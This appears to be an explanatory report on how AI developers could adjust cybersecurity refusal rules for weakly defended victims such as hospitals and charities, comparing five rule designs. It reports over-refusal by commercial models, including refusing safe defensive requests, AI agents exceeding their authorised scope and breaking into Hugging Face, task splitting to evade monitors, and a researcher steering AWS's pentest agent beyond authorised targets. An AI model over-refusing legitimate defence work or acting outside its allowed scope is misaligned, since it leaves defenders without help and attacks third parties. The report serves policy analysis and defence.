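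All three models date from 2024, so the 12.2% is not a good estimate for today's assistants. Most of the newer models that Jones and colleagues tested on websites rarely refused. But developers now also use classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and can block them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, warns that these may interrupt malware analysis and exploit testing for users without special access. So some defenders still lose help, even if the model itself would have answered.

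The study shows that true, relevant information about an honest user's situation can be associated with more refusals. Naming a hospital could have the same effect, though the researchers didn't test that.

### Can a small hospital get verified access?

One remedy is to check who the user is, since anyone can claim to have permission. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was putting less emphasis on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who uses them. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access, Blue and Red. Anthropic has had three levels since October.

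| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What anyone can do without applying | Review code, fix known flaws, sort security alerts | Review code, fix flaws, plan for likely threats |
| What an individual can apply for | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| What only organisations can apply for | Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Daybreak Red |
| Sign-in rules | Multi-factor authentication, which must resist phishing by 15 December 2026 for Defense Access | For individuals, a physical security key and an identity check |
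| Work for customers | Needs separate approval for each service | Not allowed under ordinary access, but there is a partner programme |

A rural hospital can therefore get a fair amount of help without applying. The password script is harder to get because OpenAI lists penetration testing (defenders trying to break into their own systems) under Red. The part-time IT manager can't apply for Red as an individual, so the hospital would have to apply. Only Red users get looser safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

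Neither company excludes small organisations, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. But some of the criteria suit security companies better than hospitals. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a village clinic can do little to improve security beyond its own. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose main business isn't defence. That would exclude every hospital if read literally, though Anthropic probably has other kinds of company in mind.

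The sign-in rules make sense because a criminal who stole a verified account would get a model with fewer safeguards, but they are hardest for weakly defended organisations to meet. Most charities in the British survey didn't require a second check at login. Security keys are fairly cheap, though, and only the staff who use the programme would need them. Finding time to apply may be a bigger obstacle for a part-time IT manager.

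Many small organisations pay a contractor to look after their computers, so the rules on serving customers matter as much as the rules on who can apply. Under Anthropic's programme, a security company can use its access on a customer's systems if Anthropic has approved that service. The company's own staff must operate the model, and the customer may receive only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. Only an organisation already in the programme can apply for this approval, which seems to rule out a freelance consultant with individual access.

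OpenAI's rules are less clear on this point. They let users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they also forbid using Daybreak for customers. It isn't obvious which rule applies when a charity hires a consultant to test its network. Larger contractors have another route. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) reports that approved providers can use Daybreak in managed services, where they run security on a customer's behalf.

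Cost is another barrier, and both companies have offered money. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) lists water, electricity, local government, non-profits and banking among the beneficiaries. Hospitals aren't on that list, though a hospital that is a charity or belongs to a local government might qualify. The first hands-on training is for public bodies and water systems in the United States.

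Anthropic's offer is smaller. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments. If every award were $100,000, the credits would cover 150 governments. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments.

Verified access could make a stricter rule for hospitals much less harmful to them, but only once most hospitals or their contractors have it. Until then, the organisations with the fewest security staff would be the most likely to have only the restricted version. A developer that wants a stricter rule for hospitals should therefore enrol them in its verified-access programme first.

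### Would attackers stop or use another model?

Refusing to help a criminal protects nobody if the criminal can get the same help elsewhere. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers take software that security professionals built to test their own defences and run it with "cheap, capable open models", or with commercial models reached through illegal resellers.

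An open model runs on the user's own computers, so no company can monitor its use or close the user's account. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that such models are already extremely useful for attacks. It cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released a month or two after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

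That gap matters more for the bank than for the rural hospital. An attacker may need to discover a new flaw to get into a well-defended bank, while guessing a password may be enough at the hospital. Suppose an attacker gets into the hospital 20 times out of 100 alone, 24 times with an open model and 25 times with a leading commercial assistant. If refused criminals all switch to the open model, refusing them lowers their success rate by one percentage point, instead of the five it would if they had to work alone. The expected harm that each refusal prevents falls from $2,500 to $500. The open model might not help at all against the bank, in which case refusing would be as effective as before. Stricter refusals could therefore help the victims with the weakest defences least.

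The attackers' lack of skill is a reason for more optimism. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, as saying in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which took considerable technical expertise and computing power to run. The firewall attacker mostly succeeded against weak defences, and such an attacker might struggle to set up an open model. If so, refusals mainly stop attackers who are a danger to clinics but not to banks.

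This barrier is getting lower. Axios also reports that underground markets sell access to models whose safeguards have already been bypassed, so buyers don't need to know how to do it themselves. Four months later, the NCSC treated cheap open models as a normal part of these attacks. Refusals still seem to have some effect, though, because criminals pay illegal resellers for stolen access to commercial models. Fewer would do so if open models were as good and as easy to use. The resellers' customers also still face the commercial models' safeguards, unless the resold account belongs to a verified user.

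Less skilled attackers aren't always less harmful. In an attack called JadePuffer, a single hacker used AI agents for most of the work, from writing exploits to negotiating with the victim. Walton noticed that the AI may have made up the payment address, and that the attack locked the data permanently. A victim without backups would lose that data even if it was willing to pay.

According to Martin, the NCSC believes ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. A second check at login works against criminals whichever model they use, while a refusal affects only the users of one company's model. A rule that stops an assistant from helping a hospital set up that check is likely to do more harm than good.

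### When ransomware groups banned attacks on hospitals

Some criminals have had rules about targets too. Large ransomware groups often rent their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the ransom. LockBit, one of the largest, forbade affiliates to lock files at medical institutions where that could cause deaths, but let them steal data there. These rules are a rough test of whether restrictions based on the target can work on criminals.

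In December 2022, a LockBit affiliate attacked the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, delaying patients' test results. Thirteen days later, LockBit apologised, said it had expelled the affiliate and released a free tool to unlock the files. By then the hospital had restored more than half of its priority systems itself. LockBit was also inconsistent. Earlier that year, it had published patients' data from a hospital south of Paris that refused to pay.

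LockBit knew more about victims than an AI assistant usually does, because it could see whose files its software had locked. It could also punish affiliates by cutting them off from a profitable business. The rule still didn't prevent the attack on SickKids, and a profit-seeking gang had little reason to enforce it when nobody was watching. An AI company has better motives but would usually find out about the victim later, if at all.

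A second group, ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, told its affiliates not to attack hospitals. In December 2023 the FBI seized several of its websites and offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims. ALPHV's administrator responded with a post that lifted nearly all the group's restrictions and explicitly allowed attacks on hospitals. In February 2024, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services reported in an advisory that ALPHV had listed nearly 70 victims on its leak site since mid-December, and that health care was the most common sector. The agencies thought the focus on health care was probably a response to the administrator's post. The attack on Change Healthcare also took place that February.

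The evidence is too weak to prove that the ban had been protecting hospitals. The agencies didn't publish a comparison with similar groups that kept their rules. The FBI's operation may have driven away some affiliates and made others want revenge, and ALPHV raised the affiliates' share of ransoms to 90% at the same time. Any of these changes could have altered who got attacked.

The victims on a leak site are also an incomplete sample, because groups mostly list organisations that haven't paid. If hospitals became less willing to pay, they would appear there more often even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Affiliates had also attacked health care while the ban was in force. In early 2023, ALPHV published photographs of cancer patients that it had stolen from a Pennsylvania hospital network.

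The timing is still some evidence that target rules can influence criminals who depend on a supplier. But affiliates who disliked a group's rules could join another group, much as a refused user can try another model. A ban by one AI company would probably work better if its competitors had similar bans and open models were clearly less capable.

### Effects on targeting and on security spending

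If a developer announced that it was more careful about hospitals, attackers would learn little, because many hospitals are already known to run old software. An assistant's answers about particular organisations could reveal more. Suppose an assistant estimates how weak each hospital's defences are, and a criminal asks it for the same script for 50 named hospitals. If the assistant helps with 40 and refuses ten, the criminal learns which ten it rated most vulnerable and can use another model to attack them.

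The list would be most useful to criminals if the assistant knew things that they couldn't easily find out. Refusals that mentioned missing backups or an old firewall would make this worse. A developer could avoid the problem by using the same level of caution for all hospitals, but the assistant would then be ignoring differences in how vulnerable they are. The developer could also watch for users who ask about many targets in a row, although a patient criminal could spread the questions over several accounts.

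Stricter refusals would probably have little effect on defenders' security spending. Suppose a break-in would cost the rural hospital itself $1.5 million, and a second check at login would cut the yearly chance of one from 4% to 1%. The check would be worth $45,000 a year to the hospital. If an assistant's refusals prevented one attack in five, those chances would fall to 3.2% and 0.8%, and the check would be worth $36,000. The refusals would change the hospital's decision only if the check cost between $36,000 and $45,000 a year.

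A much bigger problem is that the hospital doesn't bear all the losses. If a break-in costs $5 million including patients' losses, the check is worth $150,000 a year in total, but only $45,000 a year to the hospital.

Underinvestment predates AI safeguards. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, on weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find and exploit at scale.

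Verified access could slightly increase spending on defence, because organisations would have to improve their sign-in security to qualify for it. Those that fall just short of the requirements and can afford to meet them would benefit most. A food charity with no IT staff would get little from that incentive unless somebody else paid for the work.

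## What forms could a rule take, and how do they compare?

A developer that wants to be more careful about weakly defended organisations needs a rule that a model can apply to millions of requests. In February 2026, Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, published a framework that is one of the few public proposals for such rules in cybersecurity.

### Rating the request

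The framework describes each request along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out |
| Offensive risk | How much harm that attack could do if the user is malicious |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer contains |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve somebody's security |
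| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people ask for this |

To illustrate the first dimension, suppose a user gives an assistant the code of a company's program. Looking for typos contributes nothing to an attack, looking for security flaws contributes a little, and writing a working attack on those flaws contributes meaningfully. If the assistant finds other companies that run the program and attacks them, it does nearly all the work.

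Linder and colleagues arrived at the five dimensions by trial and error. Security experts wrote sample requests, rated them, and then looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers. When they found such a pair, they added a dimension or redefined one.

The framework offers three sample policies rather than setting a threshold. The strictest allows a request only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would make an assistant refuse a request to review a company's domain settings and suggest safer ones, because the experts rated the risk as medium, although the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues accept that such a policy would block many useful requests.

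The experts ignored whatever users said about their purpose, because a malicious user can say anything. Newer tests give another reason to ignore it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 50 security tasks with and without a line of context, such as a claim to be testing a client's systems. Three models hardly changed. With the added context, Claude Opus 5.5 answered between 37% and 51% of safe requests, down from 53%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused between 21% and 51% of risky ones, down from 55%. Taking users' stated purposes into account could therefore make some models less helpful to honest users and others more likely to help criminals.

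The target is different because it can be part of the task. In the framework's example, a user asks an agent to make three changes to a hospital's backup power system. Two are ordinary maintenance, but the third would delay the switch to emergency power unless the user still had an account at the hospital, presumably so that firing the user would endanger patients. The user can't hide the hospital from the agent, because the agent has to work on the hospital's equipment. An assistant that ignores everything users say about themselves can still take this target into account.

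Weak defences can also affect the ratings, though less directly, because offensive risk depends partly on how likely the victim is to notice the attack. The experts rated a request about Windows computers less risky than a nearly identical one about a network device, partly because antivirus software would probably catch the problem on Windows. By the same reasoning, an attack on a clinic where nobody watches the network should get a higher rating than the same attack on a bank.

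The framework's main weakness is that it rates one request at a time. An attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Hackers did this in 2025 when they used Claude Code against 30 organisations. Splitting a task can also hide the victim, since most of the parts may not need to mention the hospital. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that systems that monitor whole conversations can often detect a split task but are poor at identifying when it becomes harmful.

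The framework is also not ready to use. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary for a wider audience, describes the ratings as expert judgement rather than measurement. A working version would need software to assign them.

### Sorting the victims

A rule that takes victims into account needs a way to sort them. Jones and colleagues propose sorting targets into three groups. An agent would always refuse to attack red targets, which are government, healthcare, power grids and transport. It would always help with green targets, such as practice exercises. All other targets are yellow, and whether the agent helps would depend on the context.

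Jones and colleagues chose the red sectors because an attack there could cause immediate physical harm or disrupt society on a large scale. The list therefore reflects the size of the loss rather than how easy the victim is to harm. A ministry with excellent defences is red, while a food charity with none is yellow, like the large bank. They present the list as a starting point and say that most security work currently falls in the yellow group.

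*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts victims far more finely, into seven classes that run from individual people to abstract things such as democratic norms. It also describes which victims matter most under each of eleven ethical theories. For example, utilitarians give great weight to harms that affect many people, while followers of John Rawls put the most disadvantaged first.

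This scheme has a separate category for marginalised groups but not for weakly defended organisations. It puts companies and non-profits in the same category, so it doesn't distinguish the bank from the food charity. Khan and Prithula also rank types of harm by how hard they are to reverse, and put financial harm last because compensation or insurance can usually make up for it. That is true of the bank, but not of a charity with no insurance or reserves.

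A developer that wants to protect organisations like the charity can't rely on either scheme, and would need evidence about the particular target.

### Five designs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to test a live website's login page for weaknesses. The expected harm of such a request, averaged across all the websites people ask about, is $800. The assistant helps fully when the expected harm is below $500, gives limited help from $500 to $1,000, and refuses above that. Limited help means reviewing settings and explaining how to arrange a safe test, without touching the live site. These figures are invented.

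With one threshold for all, the assistant uses the $800 average whoever owns the site. Every user gets limited help.

A red list of protected categories adds a stricter rule for certain kinds of target. If the developer adopts a red list that includes hospitals but not banks, the assistant refuses to test any hospital's site and treats a bank's site as before.

A continuous weight multiplies the average by a number that reflects how vulnerable the victim is. Suppose the number is 2.5 for the rural hospital and 0.5 for the bank, which keeps the fivefold gap from the original example. The hospital's figure becomes $2,000 and the bank's $400, so the assistant refuses to test the hospital's site and helps fully with the bank's. This weight only corrects an average that fits neither victim. A developer that also believed in priority weighting would need a second number for it.

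A one-way rule uses the same weight but never lets it fall below 1, so evidence about the victim can add caution but never reduce it. The hospital's figure is still $2,000, while the bank's stays at $800. OpenAI already makes a similar one-way adjustment, but bases it on the user rather than the victim. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people whose accounts look high-risk.

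The fifth design relies on checks outside the model. The developer verifies who the users are and what they may test, and monitors accounts for misuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much these checks can change a model's answer. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, the standard model declined and offered safer help. The version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration but declined a request to try it on a live system. A third version, for specialised work, wrote a program for attacking live systems and ran it successfully against a local test service.

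Some products check the target as well as the user. Amazon sells an agent that tests websites, and customers must prove they own every target before a test can start (AWS, *Enable penetration test*). AWS accepts a code placed on the website or in its address records as proof. A check like this can establish whether the owner agreed to the test, which an assistant can't do in conversation.

A design that relies on outside checks still needs a rule for users whom nobody has checked, so it must be combined with one of the other designs. The comparison below pairs it with one threshold for all users.

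### Six requests

The verdicts in this table are this reference's own analysis. They use the invented figures above and don't describe how any current model behaves.

| Request | One threshold | Protected list | Continuous weight | One-way rule | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a known ransomware family spread | Help | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Write a scanner that reports known weaknesses, with no target named | Help | Help | Help | Help | Help |
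| Test a hospital's patient portal, for a user who claims to work there | Limited help | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Help if the hospital is verified, otherwise limited help |
| Test a bank's customer portal, for a user who claims to work there | Limited help | Limited help | Help | Limited help | Help if the bank is verified, otherwise limited help |
| Continue a task after the agent finds it is inside a clinic's network that the user doesn't own | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
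| Write a donation email that imitates a named charity | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All five designs agree on four of the six requests, for different reasons. The history of a ransomware family is public, and defenders need it. A general explanation gives an attacker so little uplift that multiplying it by 2.5 makes almost no difference.

The scanner has no named victim, so the list doesn't apply and both weights stay at 1. Free scanners already exist, so the uplift is low. But as with the password script, a criminal who can't get help with the hospital's portal can ask for the general tool instead.

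The agent should stop in the clinic's network because the user has no permission, and the same would be true in a bank's network. The designs would differ if permission were less clear. Suppose a company invites a test of its own network, and the agent finds a connection to a clinic's medical equipment. A one-way rule, a continuous weight, or a list that includes healthcare would each give the agent a reason to ask before going further. Under a single threshold for all, it wouldn't matter that the equipment belongs to a clinic.

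An outside check could prevent the problem altogether by limiting the agent's connections to approved systems. Developers also try to train agents to respect limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a security model in November 2026 trained to stay within the scope researchers set. But this training still relies on the agent to recognise where the scope ends, and Anthropic's models misjudged this badly in the incidents of 2026.

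The donation email has almost no honest use. The charity might want a fake appeal to train its staff to spot fraud, and verified access could allow for that. No list of critical sectors is likely to mention charities, but the developer's ban on fraud already covers the request. All five designs lead to the same result only because the user admits that the email is an imitation. If a fraudster asked for a donation appeal and claimed to work for the charity, all five would probably allow the request, because charities send such appeals every day.

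Under the protected list, the result for the bank's portal depends on who writes the list. Jones and colleagues leave banks out, but Anthropic's usage policy includes financial systems in its examples of critical systems, so a list copied from that policy would lead to a refusal for both portals.

Even when a request names a hospital, the weight changes the answer only if the average expected harm is between $200 and $1,000. Below $200, multiplying the harm by 2.5 leaves it under $500, so the assistant still helps fully. Above $1,000, the assistant refuses whoever the target is.

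### Where the designs differ

| Design | Harm prevented | Over-refusal | Ease of gaming | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Misses extra harm to vulnerable victims | The same for every target | Lying about the victim gains nothing | Very easy |
| Protected list | More, but only for listed victims | High for listed organisations' own staff | Easy, by leaving out the name | Easy |
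| Continuous weight | Most, if the weights are accurate | Lowest, if the weights are accurate | Easiest, by leaving out the name or claiming strong defences | Hard |
| One-way rule | At least as much as one threshold | Higher than with a continuous weight | Easy to leave out the name, but claiming strong defences gains nothing | Fairly easy |
| Outside checks | Depends on the checks | Low for verified users | Harder, but possible | Easy |

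The continuous weight is the best design in theory because it fits each answer to the facts about the victim, but perhaps nobody can set the weights accurately enough in practice. Saebo and colleagues asked three security experts to rate 430 demonstrations of software flaws on a four-point scale, by how little work it would take to turn each into a real attack. Two experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, but they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a demonstration belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale.

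Even two people who were guessing would agree more often on two options than on four, so the gap overstates the advantage of a simple scale. But these experts could examine the technical material they were rating. An assistant has a harder job if it must choose between a weight of 1.8 and one of 2.5 for a hospital based on one sentence from a user.

Current safeguards are far from making such fine distinctions. The same study asked ten models to analyse flaws, demonstrate them and turn them into working attacks. Five of the seven commercial models refused every request for a demonstration, including 157 that the experts considered lower-risk. Those five refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests overall. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of lower-risk demonstrations but 76% of higher-risk ones.

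A much simpler rule, to help with all analysis and refuse everything else, would have scored 0.733 on the study's main measure, where 1 is perfect. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. The comparison favors the simple rule because the researchers counted all analysis as safe and all working attacks as risky. Still, it suggests that developers should be wary of complicated rules until their systems can follow simple ones.

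The study also shows that a developer would have to put a rule about victims outside the model itself. Filters run by the companies that serve the models, or automatic switches to a different model, accounted for 99.5% of the commercial models' refusals, and the models themselves made the rest. Of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals, 863 came before the agent had examined any files. A filter that acts this early can use a hospital's name in the request, but not the old software or missing backups that the agent would find later.

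The one-way rule is harder to exploit than the continuous weight. Suppose the assistant would normally refuse a request because its average expected harm is $1,500. Under the continuous weight, a criminal who convinced the assistant that the target was a well-defended bank would cut that figure to $750 and get limited help. The same lie would leave the figure at $1,500 under the one-way rule. With that rule, a criminal who hides the target or lies about its defences gets no more help than under a single threshold for all victims.

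That protection also burdens honest users. A hospital with first-rate defences and good backups is still treated as vulnerable, and nothing it says in the conversation can lift the extra caution. American regulators can drop the extra safety margin for children in pesticide limits once they have reliable data. A developer could make a similar exception by accepting evidence of strong defences through verified access, where someone can check it, but never through the conversation.

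Honest users may also learn to leave out the hospital's name. The assistant would then lose information that could have made its help safer. For example, it might not know to avoid tests that could lock nurses out of their accounts. To avoid this, the developer could have the assistant give at least limited help with any request that has a plausible honest purpose. The hospital's IT manager would then get the same kind of help as the bank's, with more attention to patient safety.

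Outside checks could do the most to reduce over-refusal, but a user needs the right level of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the most permissive of three versions of one OpenAI model answered 95% of advanced security requests, including some about getting past login checks. The standard version answered 1.5%, and the version for the Blue tier answered 2%. A hospital IT manager with individual Blue access would therefore get hardly any more of this help than the general public.

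Verified access also has to be in place before an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Saebo and colleagues recount that leading commercial models then refused to help with critical defensive work, so Hugging Face switched to open models it ran itself. A small clinic probably couldn't do that in the middle of an attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's abilities would also prevent some legitimate work to fix weaknesses.

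People can fool outside checks too. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) describes how Richard Fan, a security researcher, got past the ownership check on Amazon's testing agent and made it target websites that Fan didn't control. But a developer can fix a faulty check for everyone at once, whereas users can tell a new lie in every conversation with an assistant that relies on their claims.

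None of the five designs does much about open models. The three open models that Saebo and colleagues tested each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests.

The designs also differ in what a developer can tell a user after a refusal. A rule like "We don't test hospital websites" is clear. With outside checks, the assistant can explain what proof would change the answer. A continuous weight is the hardest to explain, because two charities' websites can get different answers due to a small difference in hidden estimates.
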